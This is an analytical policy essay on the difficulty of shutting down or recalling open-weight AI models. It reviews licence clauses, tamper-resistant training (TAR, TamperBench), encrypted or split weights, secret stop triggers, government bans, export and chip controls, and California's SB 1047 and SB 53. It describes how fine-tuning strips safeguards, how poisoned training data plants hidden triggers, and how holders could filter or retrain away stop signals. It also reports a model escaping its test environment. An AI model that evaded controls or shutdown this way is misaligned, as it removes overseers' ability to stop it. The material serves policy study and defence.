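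Defining the target by ability deals with some of these problems, because it covers a distilled model and leaves out the Welsh one if tuning has removed the ability. However, it also covers unrelated models. For example, when Anthropic checked the exploit behind the June 2026 order, it found that Kimi K2.7, an unrelated open-weight model, could reproduce the exploit. An order based on ability would in effect regulate the whole industry, and someone would have to test new models as they appear, including about 200 Qwen derivatives a day.

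### The European Commission's one-third threshold

The European Commission has distinguished modifying a model from making a new one, though for a different purpose. The EU's AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model duties such as keeping technical documentation. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Someone who cannot find out or estimate the original figure should instead use a threshold of a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or a third of 10<sup>25</sup> if the original belongs to the Act's highest-risk class. For most models, the new provider's duties cover only the changes it made. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 also used a computing threshold to separate derivatives from new models.

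A third of the original computing is a very high threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. For a model of fixed size, computing grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens to become a provider. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, which is enough for many purposes, would use less than a thousandth of one percent of the original computing. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first.

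The threshold suits the Commission's purpose, because it spares thousands of hobbyists and small companies from a large developer's paperwork, but it would work badly as a definition of what a stop order covers. Merging and rounding weights involve no training, so people who do only that stay far below the threshold, whatever models they use. Removing a model's safeguards also takes very little computing. Under the guidelines, the threshold appears to apply to each modifier separately. If ten people in turn each added a tenth of the computing used to train the original model, the final version would have had as much training after the original's release as before it, but none of the ten would have become a provider.

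## Off-switches built into the licence or the model

A developer cannot reach copies of a model after publication, so it might try to add a way to stop them before release. Developers and researchers have proposed using licence terms, training, encryption, special hardware, or a hidden signal that makes the model stop. Each proposal assumes something about the person who holds the copy, such as that they will obey a contract or cannot afford to retrain the model.

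### Licences that reserve a right to stop use

Stable Diffusion came with a licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), that appears to contain an off-switch. Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model in violation of this License". The licensor, normally the developer, may also update the model electronically, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Another licence in the same family, reproduced in the catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, has the same wording on remote restriction.

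The clause gives the developer a right to restrict use remotely but no technical means of doing so, because a weights file cannot receive a command. The developer would need a program that contacts a server before loading the model and acts on the reply. The developer could publish such a program with the weights, but a user could load the same weights with different software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that users can trivially disable safeguards outside the model, though these still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

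The right is also narrow, because it covers only use that breaks the licence, such as exploiting minors or giving medical advice. If the developer learns after publication that a model is far more dangerous than expected, paragraph 7 gives it no right to stop a user who has kept to the rules. Paragraph 2 makes the copyright permission "perpetual" and "irrevocable", subject to the licence's other terms. The duty to run the latest version comes closer to a recall, since the developer could publish a safer replacement and expect everyone to switch. But users need only make reasonable efforts, and it is unclear what they must do if the developer withdraws the model without replacing it.

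The Llama 3.2 licence lets Meta end the agreement with a user who breaches any part of it, and the user must then "delete and cease use of" the files. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* contains the same clause. This is a recall on paper, but it applies to one user at a time and only after a breach. Meta has to learn of the breach, identify the user, and then rely on the user to delete the files.

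A user whose licence is terminated can still run the model, because the file has not changed. The developer may, however, now be able to sue, or to ask a platform or cloud company to act. Termination clauses work best on the people whose use is least worrying. The legal threat is often enough to stop a company with customers and assets to protect, but it will matter much less to an anonymous fraudster, who has already accepted greater legal risks.

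The use restrictions also get weaker as the model passes from person to person. OpenRAIL-M requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in their own terms. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the wording, points out that the licence does not specify who should be able to enforce them and gives nobody a duty to do so. If Ana fine-tunes the model and gives it to Ben, who misuses it, the original developer may have no contract with Ben, and Ana may not want to sue him. Often the restrictions are not passed on at all. Tse and colleagues observe that re-uploaded derivatives do not reliably keep them.

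Stable Diffusion's licence was adapted from one by BigScience, a research collaboration that leaves enforcement to each developer's discretion. BigScience argues that the restrictions in its licence deter misuse even when nobody is enforcing them, because a developer always could, but it concedes that their presence alone might not be enough.

### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make it harder to train away a model's safeguards, such as its refusal of dangerous requests. Its aim can be written as an optimisation problem. Let θ be the published weights, and let $A_B(\theta)$ be all the models someone could make from them by fine-tuning within a budget *B*, such as a number of training steps. Let *H* measure a model's performance on harmful tasks and *U* its performance on useful ones. The developer wants to solve

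$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\theta'\in A_B(\theta)} H(\theta')\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(\theta)\ge u.$$

In words, the developer looks for weights that give the published model a usefulness of at least *u*, but that leave it bad at harmful tasks however anyone modifies it within the budget. If usefulness were not required, the developer could solve the problem by publishing random numbers. The budget has to be limited because someone with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch, which would leave the problem with no solution.

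Nobody can check every possible modification, so researchers solve an easier problem. In 2024 Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which simulates attacks during training. In slightly simplified notation, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{useful}}(\theta).$$

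Here *a* is an attack drawn from a chosen set, $L_{\text{harm}}$ penalises an unwanted ability that returns after the attack, $L_{\text{useful}}$ penalises lost usefulness, and the two λs set the balance between them. The training program repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps as an attacker might, measures the result, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. The important change from the first formula is that this one averages over attacks the researchers thought of, instead of taking the worst case.

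TAR's early results looked good. Tamirisa and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5%. With TAR it scored 28.1%, and an average of 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Models protected by earlier methods went back above 61%. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by about 10.6 percentage points on average. It did less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

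Later tests were much less encouraging. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, using the published models. When they repeated the original tests a few times, with some chance variation between runs, both defences failed in some cases. In the worst of five runs, RepNoise left a model almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the settings tried. The original tests had therefore not found the maximum in the first formula.

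Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly specify the tools and budget of an attacker that a model can withstand. The safe's rating is useful to a shopkeeper because an alarm may bring the police within 15 minutes, whereas someone attacking a downloaded model at home can continue without interruption.

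A broader evaluation, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had built-in defences. For each combination, it searched through 40 variations and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. This limit excluded badly damaged models, which may agree to help with anything but have little help to give. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complied with harmful requests, every model reached at least 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, against 45% for the undefended one, partly because it had become worse at giving answers in the requested format.

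Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood full-strength tampering while keeping the model useful. Against a deliberately weakened attack, one defence cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such training may therefore be worth using to protect against careless users, since even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. The tests covered only refusals, so they provide little evidence about models whose developers removed dangerous material from the training data.

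Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more of hostile fine-tuning, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most users would not know how to do this, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. A defence must therefore withstand the best-equipped person willing to share, whose budget is far larger than the average user's.

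There is also a theoretical reason to doubt defences that work by making retraining slow, as many do. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of this kind that blocked ordinary fine-tuning in tests with almost no loss of usefulness. The paper then proves that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defences, including its own, by enlarging the model. The effort required grows only with the logarithm of the obstacle's size, so squaring the obstacle roughly doubles the attacker's effort. The proof does not rule out defences that work in other ways, and the paper concludes that researchers should look for those.

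Tamper-resistant training would not be an off-switch even if it worked perfectly, because the developer has to choose which abilities to suppress before publication. If someone discovered a different danger a month later, the developer could not stop the copies.

### Weights that need a key or a server

A developer can keep a real off-switch by releasing less than a complete, usable set of weights. The main designs differ in what the developer holds back.

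| Design | What the user has | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Split model | Some of the model's layers | A server that runs the other layers |
| Hardware-locked model | An encrypted file and an approved chip | A key, released only to that chip |
| Homomorphic encryption | An encrypted model that runs without being decrypted | The developer's service, to encrypt each input |
| Withheld module | A working model that lacks certain abilities | The missing module |

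Hardware locking usually relies on a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. The user downloads the encrypted weights. The chip then proves to a key server that it is genuine and running an approved program. The server sends the key into the enclave, which decrypts the weights and runs the model there, so the user gets the model's answers without ever seeing the weights. To stop the model, the developer sets the server to withhold the key.

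This works only if the key expires and the enclave has to request it again. If the chip can keep the key permanently, the developer can refuse new users but cannot stop existing ones. The chip must also withstand attacks by an owner who has physical access to it and plenty of time. One successful extraction would produce an ordinary weights file, which people could copy like any other. Casper and colleagues add that the special hardware might be too expensive for less wealthy developers, and they expect hardware locking to suit niche uses at best.

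Splitting the model avoids the need for special chips but makes the model slow, because each fragment of text requires an exchange with the server. If an exchange takes a tenth of a second, an answer of 500 fragments takes 50 seconds longer. The user may also be able to work out the missing layers from the server's replies, or train a substitute for them. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and nobody yet knows well how the difficulty grows with the size of the portion or of the model. Holding back more of the model is presumably safer, but it brings the arrangement closer to ordinary hosting.

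Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the sole ability to encrypt inputs for it, so every request would need the developer's help. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but the Qwen model that Willison ran on his laptop has hundreds of times more. Tse and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated encrypted weights or hardware-held keys on a leading model.

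Researchers have trained small models in which selected abilities sit in separate modules, so the developer can leave a module out of the release. The published part is fully open and as hard to recall as any other published model, but the developer can refuse access to the withheld module because it never released it.

Some proposals are meant to combine openness with control. OML, short for "open, monetisable and loyal", is a scheme for models that people can download and run but that work properly only with the owner's authorisation. The owner has an off-switch only if the model really needs that authorisation, in which case users lose the model if whoever issues it refuses or goes out of business. Fingerprints might help the owner catch unauthorised use, but they would not stop the model.

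Casper and colleagues do not count split, hardware-locked or homomorphically encrypted models as open-weight in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently. They discuss these designs as possible steps toward an open release. A developer could let outsiders use a model in one of these forms for some months, watch for unexpected uses, and cut off access if it found something alarming. It could no longer do so once it had published the complete weights in usable form.

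### Triggers that tell a model to stop

Before publishing complete weights, a developer could train the model to stop working whenever its input contains a secret phrase. Planting a hidden response is fairly easy. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave when given specific prompts. Researchers study this mainly as a form of sabotage, but a developer controls all its training data and could presumably plant a stop response the same way.

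The harder problem is delivering the signal. A model receives only the input that the software around it supplies, so someone has to get the phrase into that input. If a company offers the model on a public website, an official could type the phrase into the chat, but that would stop only one conversation. Processing the phrase does not change the model's weights, so the model would work normally in the next conversation. The phrase would have to be sent in every conversation, including those of other users. Only the company running the website could arrange that, and a company willing to do so could switch the model off instead.

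AI agents that browse the web are easier to reach. A developer could put the phrase on many web pages and hope the agents come across it. This might be useful in an emergency involving thousands of agents whose operators were not paying attention. But an operator who wanted to keep an agent running could filter the phrase out of incoming text or disconnect the agent from the web. A copy that had never been connected would not receive the phrase.

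Designing the model to stop unless it keeps receiving permission does not solve this. The weights contain no clock, so a model trained to stop working after a certain date must get the date from its input, which the holder controls. A model that needs a fresh code every week has a similar weakness, since the holder supplies both the code and any evidence of what week it is. To make the check reliable, the developer would have to put it somewhere the holder cannot interfere with, such as an enclave or a server, and the model would then no longer be fully open.

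The phrase would also have to stay secret. If it became known, a prankster could disable a hospital's model by putting the phrase in an email that the model was going to summarise. Holders could also filter the phrase out, or retrain their copies until they no longer responded to it. Yet the developer cannot use the phrase widely without revealing it, so it might work well only once. Tests of tamper-resistant training mostly concern refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about stop responses, but they give little reason to expect that a stop response would survive determined retraining. A careful company that found a hidden way for outsiders to shut down its software would probably treat it as a security flaw and try to remove it, even if the company had no intention of misusing the model.

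### Why the holder decides

A model's output depends on its weights, its input and the program that combines them. A person who has the complete weights on a machine they control chooses all three. They can replace a program that checks for permission and keep a stop signal out of the input. If the off-switch is in the weights, they can change the weights, though this may take skill and money.

One might object that software companies have long sold copy-protected programs to people who control their own computers, and that the protection often works well enough. A games company, however, may be satisfied if its protection lasts through the first weeks of sales and most customers pay. Someone who must halt every copy of a dangerous model needs it to hold against everyone, indefinitely. Suppose 500 people try to defeat a model's protection, and each independently has a 1% chance of success.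 The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%,$$

and that person can upload the result for everyone else. Better protection lowers the chance for each attempt, but people can go on trying for as long as the model is worth having.

A developer who wants an off-switch that works without the holder's cooperation has to withhold part of the weights, or let the weights run only on machines whose owners cannot change what the machines do.

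## Restricting use when the copies cannot be recalled

Unlike a developer, a government can order companies to stop distributing or running a model, control who buys AI chips, and punish people for keeping a copy. These measures can have three results: people use the model less because it is harder to find or run, running it becomes an offence, or nobody runs it at all. The government has shut the model down only in the third case.

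| Point of pressure | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download platforms | Public copies on sites that must obey the country's courts | Foreign sites, torrents, files people already have |
| Cloud and inference providers | Companies that offer the model, and customers who need rented machines | Private machines, foreign providers, customers who load the file themselves |
| Chips | Future buyers of advanced chips | Chips already sold, ordinary laptops |
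| Individual users | People whom police can identify and a court can try | Anonymous users, most foreigners abroad |

### Platforms and cloud companies

A permissive licence does not protect copies of a model from a government order. Microsoft had little basis for objecting when people re-uploaded VibeVoice under the MIT licence, but with a suitable law, the US government could order Hugging Face to remove every copy and block new uploads of the same files. It could not order ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba in China, to do the same. A government can try to block foreign sites, but people find other sources. Hugging Face has been hard to reach from mainland China since 2023, and developers there get the same models from mirrors and ModelScope.

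Inference providers, the companies that run models and sell access to them, are easier to police because they advertise which models they offer. A cloud company that rents out whole machines usually doesn't know what its customers run. It can see who pays, how many chips they use and how much data they move. To identify the weights, it would have to inspect customers' files, and many customers would leave if it did. A ban would quickly remove a model from public price lists but take much longer to reach someone who rents a server and copies the weights onto it.

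Governments can require cloud companies to find out more about their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule never took effect, and its reporting requirement would have covered only training, which takes far more computing than running a finished model and is therefore easier to notice.

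Several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025 without affecting its weights. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the chatbot app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices. Anyone in these countries could still download the R1 model from Hugging Face, and Microsoft and Amazon were already offering it on their own clouds.

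The regulators were worried mainly about personal data going to servers in China, and someone who runs R1's weights on their own machine sends no data there. They had not tried to stop R1 itself. Headlines announcing that a country had "banned DeepSeek" were misleading about the model, which remained available and, for most people, lawful to use.

### How much hardware a banned model needs

Pressure on cloud companies can restrict the use of a model only if people need those companies' machines to run it. The table shows how much memory the weights of three open models require at four bits per weight, excluding the working memory needed for a conversation.

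| Model | Weights | Memory | Smallest practical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A good laptop |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | About 336 GB | A desktop with very large memory |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | About 500 GB | A server with several data-centre chips, or linked desktops |

Someone who runs a model on a laptop needs nothing from a cloud company after downloading it. Even R1, a leading model when DeepSeek released it, can run without a data centre. Hobbyists ran it on a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which Apple sold in 2025 for about $10,000.

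Such a machine is slow, however. To produce each fragment of text, it has to read from memory all the weights it uses for that fragment, so for a single conversation

$$\text{fragments per second}\le\frac{\text{memory read per second}}{\text{size of the weights used per fragment}}.$$

R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights at a time, or 18.5 gigabytes at four bits. Apple's machine reads about 819 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 44 fragments of text a second. Real speeds are well below that, but still fast enough for one person asking questions.

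Someone who wanted a thousand copies working at once, each producing 40 fragments a second, would need 40,000 fragments a second. Data-centre servers handle many conversations with each pass through the weights. If one server with eight chips managed 4,000 fragments a second, the job would take ten servers, which would together draw roughly 100 kilowatts. Few people could run that at home. Most would have to rent the servers, or buy them and find a building with enough power, and in either case some company would know about it.

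So large models depend on visible data centres mainly when many people or many agents use them at once. Small models don't depend on them at all, and more models are becoming able to run without them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers are making models more efficient, which makes AI available on more kinds of device. A ban that relies on cloud companies probably works best soon after a large model appears and then gets weaker each year.

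### MacCarthy's case for outlawing a dangerous model

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that governments should use these powers anyway. He calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but he wants governments to outlaw models that fail mandatory safety reviews. He thinks the reviews would be ineffective if those models could keep circulating.

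He expects such a ban to drive a model underground. Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies would have to drop it, and ordinary companies would find it about as attractive as stolen credit cards or other dark-web goods. He adds that governments already ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images, even though some people break those laws.

MacCarthy quotes the usual objection from Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI. Peng says that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy concedes much of this. He says the enforcement problem lies with offshore facilities and with users whom US law cannot easily reach, and he proposes cooperation with China, modelled on existing police work against child abuse networks and scam centres. To give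 China a reason to cooperate, he would also require any model sold in the American market to comply with US safety rules.

The two disagree more sharply about people inside the United States. MacCarthy says they would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a big company's cloud. That is broadly true for someone who wants to run a large model for thousands of users, but not for someone who finds a torrent of a model that fits on their laptop, or for anyone who downloaded the model before the ban.

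His comparison with guns is also a poor one, because somebody has to manufacture and transport each gun. His comparison with illegal images is closer, since people can copy them as easily as weights. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, although these images were already illegal in the UK. This shows that illegal files can become more common even when almost everyone agrees they should be illegal. It doesn't show that the law has no effect, because the charity can count only what it finds, much of it from other countries, and nobody knows how many images there would be if they were legal.

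A made-up example shows how MacCarthy and Peng could both be right. Suppose a model has 100,000 users, of whom 100 intend serious harm. A ban stops 95% of the ordinary users but only 40% of the hostile ones. Total use falls by about 95%, as MacCarthy would predict. Sixty hostile users remain, and they make up 1.2% of all users, up from 0.1%, which is Peng's point. Nearly 95,000 people also lose a tool they were using harmlessly.

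Whether that is worthwhile depends on the kind of harm. A 95% reduction helps a great deal when the harm comes from ordinary use. MacCarthy mentions that, according to security researchers, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment. Such accidents can happen to careful, law-abiding companies, which are the most likely to obey a ban. Other harm requires only one determined person. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. If the answer was usable, the sixty remaining users would matter far more than the 95,000 who had stopped.

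### A ban on downloads

On January 29, 2025, days after R1 alarmed investors in American technology companies, US Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. The bill would have prohibited the import of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", starting 180 days after it became law. It defined that technology as anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and its definition of AI was broad enough to cover almost any software that helps someone make a decision.

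TechInformed (2025) read the bill as banning Americans from downloading R1, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. This reading is plausible, though the import clause doesn't mention downloads. Only people who broke the law wilfully would face criminal penalties, while other violators would face civil ones.

Even on this reading, the import clause would have left a lot of use unrestricted. It covers importing a model but not keeping or running one, so a person who already had R1 could apparently have gone on using it. The 180-day delay would have given everyone else time to download a copy. After that, someone might still have copied the file from an American friend or server without anything crossing a border, and a court would have had to decide whether that was an import. American derivatives of Qwen would have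 raised the same question. Most companies would probably have stopped using Chinese models rather than risk breaking the law.

Gupta and Reddie (2025) objected in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could damage the American technical lead it was meant to protect. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day Hawley introduced it and had not advanced by June 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

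### A ban on possession

The UK has legislated against possessing one narrow class of models. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", defined as a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a set of weights and a small LoRA adapter should both qualify.

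The offence puts pressure on both holders and platforms. A person charged with possession has a defence if they can prove that they didn't know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it. They also have a defence if they received the file without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A website that stores other people's uploads commits no offence if it didn't know about the generator and removes it promptly on finding out, so it has a strong reason to act on a warning. The offence also covers UK nationals and companies when they act abroad.

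The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the target is offenders who tune existing models for this purpose, often by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The IWF found an anonymous web page linking to models tuned to depict 128 named victims. Developers of general image models are not the target. Someone who loses an illegal tuned model can therefore probably still get the lawful base model and tune it again, although the new tuning is a further offence.

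This narrow definition makes a possession ban much easier to justify. Almost nobody has a good reason to keep such a model, and the government can exempt the few who do, such as organisations that test what models can do. A ban is harder to justify for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because the people who fix those flaws want it too. Such a ban would need a way to license thousands of legitimate holders, and in the United States it might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections either way.

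The British offence has no record of enforcement because, as of late August 2026, the government had not brought it into force. Once it does, police will have to find the files. The same Act lets border officers make a traveller unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect it contains abuse material. They then scan it for images already in a police database, which takes about 15 seconds. Police could presumably build a similar scan for known models, but one that relied on checksums would miss modified copies. More often, police will probably find a model because its owner sold it, shared it or came under investigation for something else.

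### Where export controls still work

Export controls restrict goods and information leaving a country, so they are poorly suited to a file that has already been copied around the world. Khawam argues that whether they can still help depends on finding the right chokepoints.

The US government has already declined to restrict published weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule covered only closed models, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Commerce reasoned that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a hostile buyer would have no reason to smuggle it. Each stronger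 open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. Commerce never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

American export controls on weights would do nothing about a model that a foreign company publishes from abroad. For example, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, without the involvement of any American exporter. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, puts the model within one generation of the best American ones. An article in Just Security points out that export controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

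Chips are a better point of control than model weights, because a company cannot copy a chip by downloading a file. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out significant amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The data centres must check who owns their customers. They have a reason to comply even outside the United States, because they want to keep buying American chips.

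The rule is meant to keep those companies from training advanced models. It does not restrict which models anyone runs, and a criminal group elsewhere could rent a few servers for Kimi K3 without triggering it. But the US government could also use chip sales to restrict a particular model, by selling only to buyers who promise not to host it. That would give American officials some influence over large-scale use in countries where they have no other authority. It would have little effect on a data centre that already had all the chips it needed or could buy them from China.

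### Switching off the chips

Some researchers and officials have proposed building the control into the chip. In the most developed version, each chip contains a small protected circuit that allows full speed only while it holds a valid licence. The licence is a short message signed with a regulator's secret key, and it expires after a set amount of time or computing. If the regulator refuses to issue another, the chip slows down or stops.

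A chip that stops unless it receives a new licence is harder to evade than a remote "off" command, which an owner could avoid by disconnecting the machine. It also avoids the main weakness of an off-switch trained into the weights, which is that the owner can remove it by retraining the model. To get around the chip's licence check, the owner would have to break into the chip or steal the regulator's key. The key would be an attractive target, since a thief might use it to issue licences to anyone. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, publicly opposed kill switches in August 2025, arguing that they would create a vulnerability for attackers to exploit.

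A larger problem for anyone trying to stop a particular model is that a chip cannot distinguish the arithmetic of a banned model from that of a permitted one or a weather forecast. If the regulator refuses a licence for a chip, everything running on it stops, and the regulator still has to find out which chips are running the banned model.

The chip could instead check the weights before running them. A list of banned files would have the same weakness as a checksum scan. A list of approved files would be much harder to evade, and games consoles use a similar system to keep out unauthorised games. But the chip would then block every unapproved model, including a student's experiment and a hospital's private fine-tune. The approving body would also need a reliable way to stop people disguising a language model as another kind of calculation.

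None of this would affect chips that people already own, including those in laptops that will keep working for years. To prevent all use of a model small enough to run on a laptop, governments would have to put the control into every new processor that could run it, including those in home computers. Every country that makes processors would have to agree, and people could still run the model on their old machines until those wore out.

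## What shutdown and recall mean in bills and laws

A legal duty to stop a model can cover every copy of its weights, whoever runs them, or only the copies the developer controls, meaning those on machines it owns, rents or can command by contract. The two duties are the same for a hosted model, because the developer controls every copy, but a developer that has published its weights can comply only with the narrower one. Few legislators have explicitly chosen between them. California's did in 2024, after months of complaints about their first attempts.

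### How SB 1047 came to cover only controlled copies

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required a developer to build the capability for a "full shutdown" before it began training a sufficiently large model. The requirement's effect on open-weight models depended on the definition of "full shutdown", which legislators rewrote in June and again before the final vote.

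At the start of June, the bill defined a full shutdown as halting a model "including all copies and derivative models". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) prints this wording alongside its replacement. The same sentence limited the shutdown to computers and storage devices held or controlled by the original developer or by the operator of a "computing cluster", including machines rented remotely. Without that limit, the requirement would have been impossible to meet. A cluster had to be capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, roughly 100,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The definition therefore covered a stranger's copy if it was in a very large data centre, but not if it was on a laptop.

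An exclusion then removed most of those strangers' copies. It covered copies received under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. A public licence that anyone can accept, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, would have qualified, but not one granted case by case, like the licence Meta gave researchers for the first LLaMA. Presumably the drafters thought a developer who picks its licensees can make them agree to a shutdown.

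The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion didn't go far enough and, with some justification, that it was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The committee accepted that the shutdown requirement had worried open-source developers all along. For its hearing on June 18, it proposed a simpler definition, under which a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, a covered model itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". It said developers could now build the shutdown into the hardware that trains or runs a model, and it assured people who download models that their copies "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

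The June wording still had a gap, because it applied the condition about control only to derivatives. The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded file would probably have been exempt. But a lawyer could have argued that the file was "a covered model", which the definition included without any condition. The final text, California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), closed the gap by applying the condition to the model as well. A full shutdown now meant halting the model's training and halting every copy and derivative that the developer controlled.

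The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* concludes that a developer would have had no duty to shut down released copies outside its control.

However, the bill did not define "controlled". A developer surely controls a copy on a server it rents. If it licenses the weights to a cloud company that sells access to them, control presumably depends on whether the contract lets the developer demand that the company stop running the model. A developer could then have reduced its shutdown duty by negotiating contracts without that right.

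The bill covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. In June 2024 the committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the threshold number of operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

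The definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting mistake. It included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Most fine-tuning costs far less, so a literal reading would have excluded most fine-tuned copies. A developer might have claimed that its own lightly tuned version was exempt from the shutdown duty, but a court would probably have rejected the claim because the tuned version was still a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

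SB 1047 would largely have let developers decide when to carry out a full shutdown. Each would have had to describe in a written safety protocol when it would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The June version would also have let courts order a shutdown in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading.

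### The disclosure that SB 53 lost

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, focused on making developers explain their safety practices. In July 2025 the same committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control" in a critical incident. Its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), stressed that developers would not have to keep that ability. A company that both hosted and published a model could have complied by stating that it could shut down its own service but could not stop downloaded copies. The proposal would have placed very little burden on developers, and officials would have known in advance which ones they could usefully call in an emergency.

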